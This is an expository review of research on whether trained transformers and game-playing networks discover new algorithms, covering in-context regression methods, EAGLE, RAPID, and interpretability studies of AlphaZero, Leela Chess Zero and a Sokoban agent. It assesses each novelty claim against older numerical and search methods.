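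Other researchers have continued to defend a connection between in-context learning and gradient descent. Like Dai and colleagues, *Learning without training* (2025) treats in-context learning as an implicit update to the weights. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They proved that attention can weight the attempts by their scores in much the same way as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Neither result establishes that a language model learns from its prompt by gradient descent, because a prompt can have the same effect as a weight change that gradient descent did not produce.

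*From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that the large models GPT-4 and Claude 3 can do regression from examples in the prompt, but described the role of gradient descent in pretrained models as still under debate. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question.

### Different tasks, different methods

Transformers may use different algorithms depending on how they were trained. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. When the training data came from a few chains, the network memorised them, then used the prompt to identify the chain and look up its probabilities. When the data came from many chains, the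 network used an induction circuit to count what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen. With an intermediate number of chains, the network first learned to count, then switched to memorising with more training.

Counting transitions and identifying a source from its statistics are both standard methods. Gibson and colleagues describe the memorising circuit as novel, but their finding is about how transformers carry out a known calculation. The circuit compresses the sequence into a summary of which chain produced it, and this summary changes how later layers respond.

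D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, used sequences in which each token depends on one of the previous m tokens. A hidden set of probabilities, λ, determines how often the token depends on the one just before it, the one before that, and so on. These probabilities change with every sequence, so the network has to estimate them from the prompt. Ordinary gradient descent is awkward here, because a step could make a probability negative or stop the total from being 1. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying instead of adding:

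$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h \lambda_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

where $\ell_g$ measures how much a small increase in $\lambda_g$ would improve the fit to the sequence.

If all the probabilities start out equal, one step of this rule is a softmax, which an attention head computes. D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that uses this fact. The first layer estimates how likely each earlier position is to be responsible for each token. The second averages these estimates over the sequence, and the third applies a softmax to the averages. For example, if m is 2, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and the head multiplies them by 2 before the softmax, the estimated probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31.

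Transformers trained from scratch closely matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. For short sequences, one step provably approximates the best possible prediction, which would require an integral with no exact formula. More steps help on longer sequences, but running the method until it converges makes the predictions worse again. The algorithm is a rediscovery, since D'Angelo and Flammarion trace mirror descent to a 1983 book by Nemirovski and Yudin.

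In regression, a transformer can also end up with a faster method than the one it was taught. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, studied a single linear attention layer that writes out a series of estimates of $w$, as a language model writes out a chain of thought. In the first stage of training, the model learned to copy the steps of gradient descent. In the second, the only target was the true $w$, and every estimate in the series counted towards the loss. The model's later estimates came to approximate

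$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t g_t + \beta_t(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient. This is the heavy-ball method, another name for momentum. The model can use it because its earlier estimates are still in the text, where attention can read them.

Cai and Cao proved that training leads to this method, but only if the weights start in a particular pattern, one block of them stays frozen, and each prompt has at least ten times as many examples as there are numbers in an input. They identified the algorithm by following the weights mathematically through training, so they did not have to reverse-engineer a finished network. They put "new" in quotation marks when describing the model's discovery. The heavy-ball method was new to the model, which had been exposed only to gradient descent, but Boris Polyak published it in 1964.

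## Are the numerical methods extracted from transformers new?

Momentum, mirror descent and Newton's iteration were all decades old when researchers found them, or something close to them, in transformers trained on regression. Two papers make stronger claims of novelty. A 2024 paper describes a method for regression on data with an unknown amount of noise, and a 2025 paper describes EAGLE, an algorithm for filling in missing parts of a matrix. Both give explicit formulas, so their claims are unusually easy to check.

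### Regression with an unknown amount of noise

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, made the usual regression task harder by adding random noise to the targets. Each prompt had 20 examples of 10 numbers and its own noise level, σ, which the network had to work out for itself. For someone who knows σ, the best method here is ridge regression:

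$$w = (XX^T + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

Ridge regression is least squares with an extra term that pulls the weights towards zero. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it roughly multiplies the least squares answer by n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples and σ is the noise level. With 20 examples, that factor is 0.95 when σ is 1 and 0.44 when σ is 5, so assuming the wrong noise level can add substantial error.

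The researchers trained linear-attention networks with one to seven layers. In some of them, they allowed only diagonal weight matrices, which leaves four numbers per layer:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \omega_{xx}\,S x_i + \omega_{xy}\,y_i a$$

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + \omega_{yx}\,(a\cdot x_i) + \omega_{yy}\,q\,y_i$$

Here $S=\sum_j x_jx_j^T$, $a=\sum_j y_jx_j$ and $q=\sum_j y_j^2$. Each ω controls how much one kind of information affects another. GD++ uses only two of them, $\omega_{yx}$ for the gradient step and $\omega_{xx}$ for the change to the inputs. The other two let the network respond to noise.

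The parameter $\omega_{yy}$ multiplies each target by $1+\omega_{yy}q$. If it is negative, the targets shrink more when they are larger, and noise makes them larger. At first, the sum $q$ is a crude measure of noise, because large hidden weights also make the targets large. After a gradient step, the $y$ values contain mostly what the current model does not fit, so $q$ measures noise better.

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that one gradient layer and one rescaling layer are enough if there are only two possible noise levels and very many examples. In their simplified setting, the ideal multiplier is 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.1 for σ = 3. The two layers can produce any multiplier of the form b + cσ², and 0.55 − 0.05σ² gives both values exactly. But for σ = 2 it gives 0.35 instead of 0.2, which suggests why a wider range of noise levels needs more layers.

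The number $\omega_{xy}$ adds information about the targets to the inputs, so it affects predictions only in later layers. If the next layer takes a gradient step, the size of that step is roughly proportional to

$$1+\omega_{xy}\sum_i r_i^2$$

where $r_i$ is the error that least squares leaves on example i. A negative $\omega_{xy}$ therefore means smaller steps on noisier data. This has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early, a standard way to avoid fitting noise. The calculation ignores a second effect of $\omega_{xy}$ on the inputs, which the researchers describe as unknown. They also show that the full set of updates resembles momentum, except that matrices take the place of momentum's two constants.

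The table shows how much each method's loss exceeded that of ridge regression with the true σ. The "full" networks had no restriction on their weight matrices.

| Method | σ between 0 and 3 | σ between 0 and 5 | σ between 0 and 7 | σ = 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 0.222 |
| Diagonal network, 7 layers | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| Full network, 5 layers | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.016 |
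| Full network, 7 layers | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Ridge with estimated noise | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Ridge with tuned noise estimate | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.021 |

Vladymyrov and colleagues conclude that networks with five or more layers match or beat tuned ridge regression. This is roughly right, though tuned ridge regression was slightly ahead of the five-layer networks when the maximum σ was 2, 3 or 4, and ahead of the seven-layer networks only when it was 3. GD++ did about as well as ridge regression that used a single fixed guess at the noise.

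Ridge regression also benefits from inverting a matrix, which linear attention can't do directly. A version using gradient descent instead of the inversion needed about 100 iterations to match ridge regression with estimated noise. However, the networks' constants came from training on exactly this kind of problem. When σ was always 1 or 3 in training, the full network had the lowest error on those two noise levels but did worse than the diagonal network on noise levels absent from training.

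For the diagonal networks, the formula is exactly what the network computes. The networks in these experiments had a single attention head, which leaves only three of each layer's four numbers free, so a seven-layer diagonal network is an algorithm with 21 constants. The paper explains what each term can do in isolation, but gives no general rule for choosing the constants on a new problem. A programmer could copy them from a trained network, but they would suit only similar data, and ridge regression is easier for a problem with 10 unknowns.

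Vladymyrov and colleagues call the method novel, though the related work they discuss is almost entirely about transformers. Statisticians have used data to decide how far to shrink an estimate since at least the James–Stein estimator of 1961, and early stopping and momentum are standard. The method looks like a new combination of known techniques. The researchers acknowledge that they studied simplified linear models and mostly diagonal weights, and that they don't know whether the algorithm is optimal or the results extend to larger datasets and more realistic transformers.

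### Filling in a missing block

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, gave linear-attention transformers a matrix with one block missing:

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & C\\ B & D\end{bmatrix}$$

The network receives A, B and C and has to predict D. This is possible because the rows of B are weighted sums of the rows of A, and the same weights relate D to C, so B = WA and D = WC for some matrix W. Linear regression is a special case in which the columns of A are the example inputs, B is the row of targets, C is the query and D is the answer. In most of the training runs, A had 18 rows and 18 columns and D was a two-by-two block.

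The researchers simplified the trained network until they could read it. They first cut the number of attention heads per layer from eight to one, which had little effect on the error. Next they set small weights to zero and grouped the rest into a few shared values, checking that the network still performed as well. The product of the query and key weights was then almost exactly a diagonal matrix, with one repeated number for the columns of A and B and zero for the others. The product of the value and output weights was also nearly diagonal, with two repeated numbers. Each layer therefore had three numbers, and their size followed a simple pattern from layer to layer. Substituting these matrices into the attention formula gives

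$$A \leftarrow A-\eta\rho\,AA^TA, \qquad B \leftarrow B-\eta\rho\,BA^TA$$

$$C \leftarrow C-\gamma\rho\,AA^TC, \qquad D \leftarrow D+\gamma\rho\,BA^TC$$

where η and γ are constants and ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. D starts at zero.

The formula fits the network well. The mean squared difference between the formula's values and the network's activations peaked at about 0.0005. Fixing the ratio of γ to η at 1.92 in every layer gave a squared prediction error of 0.00035, while the network's was about 0.001.

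### How the conditioning step works

The first pair of updates lowers A's condition number, measured here on its nonzero singular values. The second pair uses the improved A to move the estimate of D towards the answer. If η is 1/3 and we rescale A and B after each step so that A's largest singular value is 1 again, every other singular value s changes by the rule

$$s \leftarrow \tfrac12 s(3-s^2)$$

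Suppose A is a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.1, B is the row (3, 0.4), and C is a column of two ones. The hidden W is (3, 4), so D should be 7. The table shows how the estimate changes with γ = 1, alongside plain gradient descent with the same first step.

| Step | Condition number of A before the step | D from EAGLE | D from gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
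| 2 | 6.7 | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.32 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.72 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.46 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 5.56 | 3.23 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 6.59 | 3.27 |
| 8 | 1.04 | 6.97 | 3.31 |
| 9 | 1.002 | 6.9999 | 3.35 |

Both methods immediately get the contribution of 3 from the strong direction. Gradient descent then closes only 1 per cent of the remaining gap at each step, so it needs more than 1,000 steps to get as close as EAGLE does in nine. In EAGLE, the weak singular value grows by a factor of almost 1.5 at each early step, so the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the condition number. Once s is close to 1, each step roughly squares its distance from 1 (second-order convergence).

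Vladymyrov and colleagues had already used this argument to prove that GD++ is a second-order method. With condition number κ, and with suitable constants, it reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps that grows as

$$\log\kappa+\log\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

An earlier analysis by Ahn and colleagues had not established a fast rate. The proof may also explain why Fu and colleagues found that transformers keep pace with Newton's method. Lutz and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for EAGLE.

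Their theorem uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, but the trained network has η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9. If ρ were exact, η = 1 would reduce the largest singular value to zero in one step. The network avoids this because training fixes ρ to suit roughly the largest matrix in a typical batch. For a matrix 60 per cent as large, the effective constants are about 0.36 and 0.68, much closer to the theorem's. The researchers attribute occasional spikes in the training loss to unusually large matrices, which seem to make the network fail. People improved on the network's method by having the separate EAGLE program measure the largest singular value every time. In one set of tests, scaling both constants by anything from 0.2 to 2 made hardly any difference.

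### Splitting or shrinking the computation

Lutz and colleagues also trained networks under two restrictions, and both kinds learned the same basic update. In the distributed version, each attention head could read only the part of A and B stored on one of three machines. The design allowed the heads to share much more, but each learned to condition its own part and send the others only its changes to C and D, which the machines then average.

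The speed of this version depends on how well each machine's data covers the possible directions. The researchers measure coverage with an index α, which is 1 if every machine's data covers every direction and small if most machines lack some direction. (They write that α is also 1 when the machines' data are orthogonal, but their formula gives 1/2 for two such machines.) The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/α, and the method is second-order only when α is 1. In the noise-free case that the theorem covers, the guarantee is strongest when every machine's data covers every direction, but each machine could then work out W without any communication.

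In their experiments, gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds as EAGLE. They did not compare the distributed version with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method from 1952, saying it would require machines to share all their data. That seems wrong, because conjugate gradient only needs to multiply the combined matrix by vectors, and the machines can do their parts of the multiplication separately and add up the results. Each would send a message about the same size as EAGLE's.

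Under the other restriction, the attention matrices had rank 5, too low to treat all 18 columns separately. These networks learned to mix the columns into five random-looking combinations and run the update on those. This technique, which numerical analysts call sketching, makes each step faster but requires more steps. For a matrix with 240 columns, a full step took 21 milliseconds and a step with 30 combinations took 5, but the sketched version should need about eight times as many steps. On those figures, sketching doesn't save time overall, although the networks' method beat some other sketching methods.

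### What is left that is new?

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that von Oswald and colleagues had already found the same update for regression with a single target and called it GD++. They object to the name because the network was never trained to find W, and because the method improves A and the prediction together instead of conditioning first and then taking a gradient step. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how the method is described and doesn't make the algorithm new.

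They also show that, with the theorem's constants and the rescaling, the update for A is

$$A \leftarrow \tfrac12(3I-AA^T)A$$

This is a textbook form of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which goes back to the 1933 paper by Schulz that Fu and colleagues drew on. They say EAGLE extends it beyond positive matrices. But their references include a 1965 paper by Ben-Israel whose title refers to an iterative method for the generalized inverse "of an arbitrary matrix", so using iterations of this kind on non-square systems isn't new either.

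The distributed version is the best candidate for a new method, but it closely resembles an older one. Once a machine has conditioned its data, $AA^T$ is proportional to a projection, a matrix that keeps the directions the data covers and removes the rest. Every later round averages the machines' projections. This is essentially the block form of a method that Gianfranco Cimmino published in 1938, which Lutz and colleagues do not cite. The new part is that EAGLE uses Newton–Schulz to prepare the projections while the averaging is already under way.

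Lutz and colleagues report that EAGLE needs about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient at a condition number of 10,000, but each iteration takes much more arithmetic. In their main tests, A had 240 rows and columns and B had two rows. At that size, a conjugate gradient step takes about 115,000 multiplications. An EAGLE step multiplies whole matrices and takes about 28 million, or 240 times as many. Even with 100 times fewer steps, EAGLE does more than twice as much arithmetic, though modern chips are very efficient at multiplying large matrices. A direct solver does the whole job with roughly as much arithmetic as one EAGLE step. Lutz and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe EAGLE as matching direct methods "up to a log factor", which refers to the number of steps.

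### From EAGLE to a standalone preconditioner

The main follow-up comes from the same group at Boston University. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, moved from linear attention to ordinary softmax attention and from regression to classification. They randomly shuffled the order of the features and the class labels inside every layer, so that the network couldn't rely on an arbitrary order. Its predictions stayed almost the same, but its weights became much easier to read. In each layer, examples with similar features or labels pull each other's features and labels together. The researchers place this method in the same family as mean-shift and label propagation, established techniques for clustering data and spreading labels. They predicted that unlabelled examples would help the method, and networks retrained on prompts containing such examples learned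 the same kind of update.

The group made a more ambitious claim in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, November 2026). They trained 30-layer softmax transformers to solve systems of 15 linear equations, this time rotating the coordinates at random in every layer. A formula with two constants per layer explained over 98 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions. The formula adds multiples of some equations to others, as in school algebra, so the solution stays the same. Across the layers, the median condition number of $XX^T$ fell from about 3,000 to below 10, although training had rewarded only correct answers.

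The researchers turned this into an algorithm called RAPID, which doesn't need a network. RAPID is a preconditioner, meaning that it converts a system of equations into an equivalent one that is easier to solve. It works on symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues. At each step it rotates the matrix at random, finds the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, and adds a small multiple of the row that entry points to. It then does the same to the columns. Take

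$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{bmatrix}$$

which has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 and so a condition number of 3. Adding 0.2 times each row to the other, and then doing the same with the columns, changes the eigenvalues to 0.96 and 0.72. The condition number falls to 1.33.

The researchers took the general form of the update from the network, along with the rule that it should favour small entries. They added the random rotations, a fast way to compute them, the choice of a single entry per row and the step size. So the fidelity figure applies to the two-constant formula, not to RAPID.

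RAPID has a better claim to novelty than EAGLE because the paper compares it with the main families of preconditioners, not just with other work on transformers. Parts of the idea are old, though. Jacobi's eigenvalue method of 1846 also repeatedly selects and removes off-diagonal entries, but it uses rotations, which leave the condition number unchanged. Numerical analysts have also studied improving a system by making pairs of its rows closer to perpendicular. For now, RAPID is probably best classed as a new combination, though specialists have had only a few weeks to look for earlier versions.

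RAPID worked on matrices very unlike those in training. On 31 matrices from a public collection of real problems, 500 steps of RAPID cut the average condition number from about 95,000 to 4,600, and the average number of conjugate gradient steps from 266 to 41. The condition number fell for all 31 matrices at every step count the researchers tried. They also proved that an idealised version can bring any such matrix to any chosen condition number, but they have no proof for the practical version.

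Each RAPID step takes somewhat more computation than a conjugate gradient step, so running 500 of them to save 225 conjugate gradient steps makes sense only if someone needs to solve many systems with the same matrix. Even then, by a rough count, 500 steps on a matrix with 1,024 rows take about 30 times as much arithmetic as factorising the matrix directly. Preconditioners are most useful for matrices that are mostly zeros and too large to factorise. RAPID's rotations fill in those zeros, and Lutz and colleagues leave that problem and a proper comparison of running times to future work.

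## What has been found inside game-playing networks?

Transformers trained on regression solve problems that people can solve well, so it isn't surprising that most of the methods found inside them were already known. Board games look more promising. The best chess and Go programs have been far stronger than any person for years, and some of them learned without seeing any games played by people, so they may contain ideas that no human player has had.

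### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network reads a position and outputs a policy over the legal moves and a value, which predicts the game's result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. It follows many lines of play from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest

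$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions it led to. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 80 tries scores 0.57. A move with Q = 0.4, P = 0.1 and four tries scores 0.6, so the search tries the second move next. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

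AlphaZero trains only on games it plays against itself, which is called self-play. Training moves the policy towards the share of tries that each move received in the search, and the value towards the game's result. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so imitating it improves the network, which improves the next search.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that the network represents chess at least partly in terms human players would recognise. They used probes to predict many human chess concepts from its activations, and many of these became predictable during the same period of training in which its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Because probes need human labels, they could find only concepts people already knew, and the network may contain others.

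There are signs that chess networks also contain unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a different chess transformer, with 270 million weights, for human concepts such as control of the centre. The probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". However, the drop in accuracy shows only that the human concepts are harder to read in the deeper layers. Those layers might contain new concepts, or they might just discard information that is no longer needed for choosing a move.

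### Look-ahead in a chess network

AlphaZero's code is proprietary, so outside researchers mostly study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Recent versions of Leela use a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Even without tree search, this network plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network plays this well purely by recognising patterns or also works out future moves internally.

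Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, although the knight never goes there. To test this, they made a small change to each position that ruined the solution, then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

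In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Leaving out the square where the first move lands and the square the researchers had changed, patching the most influential other square would on average have cut it only to 37 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention weight in that head to zero would have cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of an untrained network.

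*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests and found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh moves. It also found evidence that the network represents more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other.

Chess players and chess programs have always looked ahead, so at this level of detail the network has rediscovered a known method. Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithm, and the details may contain something new.

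Leela also sometimes computes a better move than the one it plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The solution usually involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value output was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. When the researchers steered the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Someone who studied only the network's chosen moves would have missed these solutions, though they are only answers to ordinary puzzles.

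### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have got much closer to a full algorithm in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The agent can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of the rules. It solves more levels when given extra steps of computation before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the trained network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it this extra computation. They could also predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its activations.

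Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions showed plans growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers then added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than usual. In the last layer, this worked 98.8 per cent of the time for the agent's own path and 80.6 per cent of the time for a box's path, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent respectively for random vectors.

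In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how the weights build such a plan. The network keeps several grids of numbers, called channels, each the size of the board. In some of them, a high number on a square means "push the box right from here", and other channels do the same for the other directions. The plan develops as follows:

- The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
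- Small blocks of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend each path a square at a time. Some extend it forwards from a box and others backwards from a target.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights spread these back along the path, which erases dead ends.
- If two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

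Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that they thought held the plan, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. They also used their understanding of the network to make it solve a larger level. It had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. They describe their reverse-engineering as partial, and they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

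Searching from both ends at once is a textbook method called bidirectional search. Bush and colleagues say only that the network's method differs from the planning algorithms commonly used in reinforcement learning. The network has no explicit measure of path length and tends to pick short paths because they connect first. C. Y. Lee's 1961 algorithm for routing wires used the same idea, finding a shortest path by spreading outwards across a grid. The network's planning method is therefore mostly a rediscovery, although the way it erases dead ends may be a new combination.

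### Searching for concepts without labels

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find chess ideas that people lack, which none of the studies above tried to do. They published a revised version in *PNAS* in 2025, titled *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They had access to AlphaZero itself, and their method needs no human labels, so in principle it can find a concept that has no name.

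They assume that each concept has its own direction in the activations. Their main idea is that a good plan has a purpose. If AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play over another, the positions along the chosen line should contain more of whatever the plan is meant to achieve, such as active pieces. The method looks for a vector v that gives every position on the chosen line at least as high a score as its counterpart on the worse line:

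$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ holds the network's activations t moves into the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ holds those for the worse line, and T is the length of the line. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

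Taken literally, the best solution is v = 0, which satisfies every constraint at no cost. To get a useful answer, we can require the chosen line to win by at least 1 at each step. Suppose the network has only two activations:

| Position | Chosen line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| After move 2 | (5, 1) | (1, 3) |

The vector (0, 1) uses only the second activation. It works after move 1, where the scores are 2 against 1, but fails after move 2, where they are 1 against 3. The vector (0.4, 0.2) works at both steps, and the sizes of its entries add up to 0.6. The vector (0.5, 0) also works at both steps, with scores of 1.5 against 0.5 and then 2.5 against 0.5. Its total is 0.5, the smallest possible, so by this method the plan is about whatever the first activation measures.

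The real problem is much less constrained. Schut and colleagues compare the chosen line with several worse ones that branch off at different points. Three worse lines with eight positions each give about two dozen inequalities, while one of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations. With so many more activations than inequalities, some vector will almost always satisfy the inequalities, even if no general idea lies behind the chosen line. Most candidates are therefore likely to be useless or to describe a single position, and the filters have to remove them.

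### The teachability filter

Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 rating points, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the other. Choosing positions this way favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each candidate vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separates the chosen line from a worse one. A real concept should be teachable, meaning that a learner who lacks it does better on unseen prototypes after studying some examples. The learner was a checkpoint of AlphaZero, a copy saved partway through training. They picked the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the final network's in less than 20 per cent of the test positions. They then trained it to match the final network's policy on some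 of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20 per cent rule for choosing the learner, so it doesn't necessarily mean that learners tried and failed to learn all of them.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the learners trained on them did as well on unseen prototypes as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of its original training. They also improved much more than learners trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain did not come simply from imitating a stronger player. But they also did better than those learners on random positions, which suggests that the prototypes teach something about good chess in general as well as one specific concept.

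Passing this filter is also weak evidence that people can learn a concept or that it is new to them. An earlier checkpoint has the same design as the final network and already shares some of its representations, so it might easily learn a concept that a person can't. The checkpoint might also lack an idea that chess players have known for centuries.

### The novelty filter

Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters to find out which concepts people might lack. They fed 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way, so together they have rank 1, while (1, 2) and (2, 1) have rank 2. Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts in the games.

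| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, or about 5 per cent. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23.

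They then gave each concept a novelty score. From each set of games they took k directions, $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's, and measured how well a weighted sum of those directions could reproduce the concept vector:

$$\min_\beta\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2-\min_\gamma\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

Suppose v is (3, 4) and k is 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the closest point to v along it is (3, 0), with an error of 4² = 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the closest point is (0, 4), with an error of 3² = 9. The score is 16 − 9 = 7, so the concept fits AlphaZero's games better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried.

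The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

### Does a high score mean that people lack the concept?

The novelty filter is a fairly weak test. The score compares two fits, so a concept can pass even if neither set of directions fits it well, as in the example. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's own games, so we should expect most of them to fit those games better.

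A more basic problem is that the filter doesn't measure human knowledge directly. It compares the games "through the lens of the AZ network", as Schut and colleagues put it, so a high score shows only that a pattern in AlphaZero's activations is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games. People may still know the idea. Every grandmaster knows how to give checkmate with only a bishop, a knight and the king, for example, but this ending is so rare that a sample of 17,184 positions might not contain it. The filter could then count a direction for it as new to humans. The opposite error is also possible, because a position from a human game may contain a pattern that AlphaZero's network detects but neither player noticed. The filter would count that pattern as human.

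The difference in rank could also arise simply because AlphaZero's network learned from its own games, and so may draw finer distinctions between the kinds of positions that occur in them. Repeating the comparison with a network trained only on human games could test this. If the human games then had the higher rank, the difference would reflect the network's training more than what people know.

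Schut and colleagues argue that more varied positions don't explain the result, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input. But the input's rank mostly reflects which pieces stand on which squares, not how they are combined, and later layers respond to combinations. Schut and colleagues also say they used enough positions that the sample size doesn't affect the ranks. Using more positions than activations does keep the sample size from capping the rank, but both ranks at layer 19 are only about half the maximum, so more games might still add new directions.

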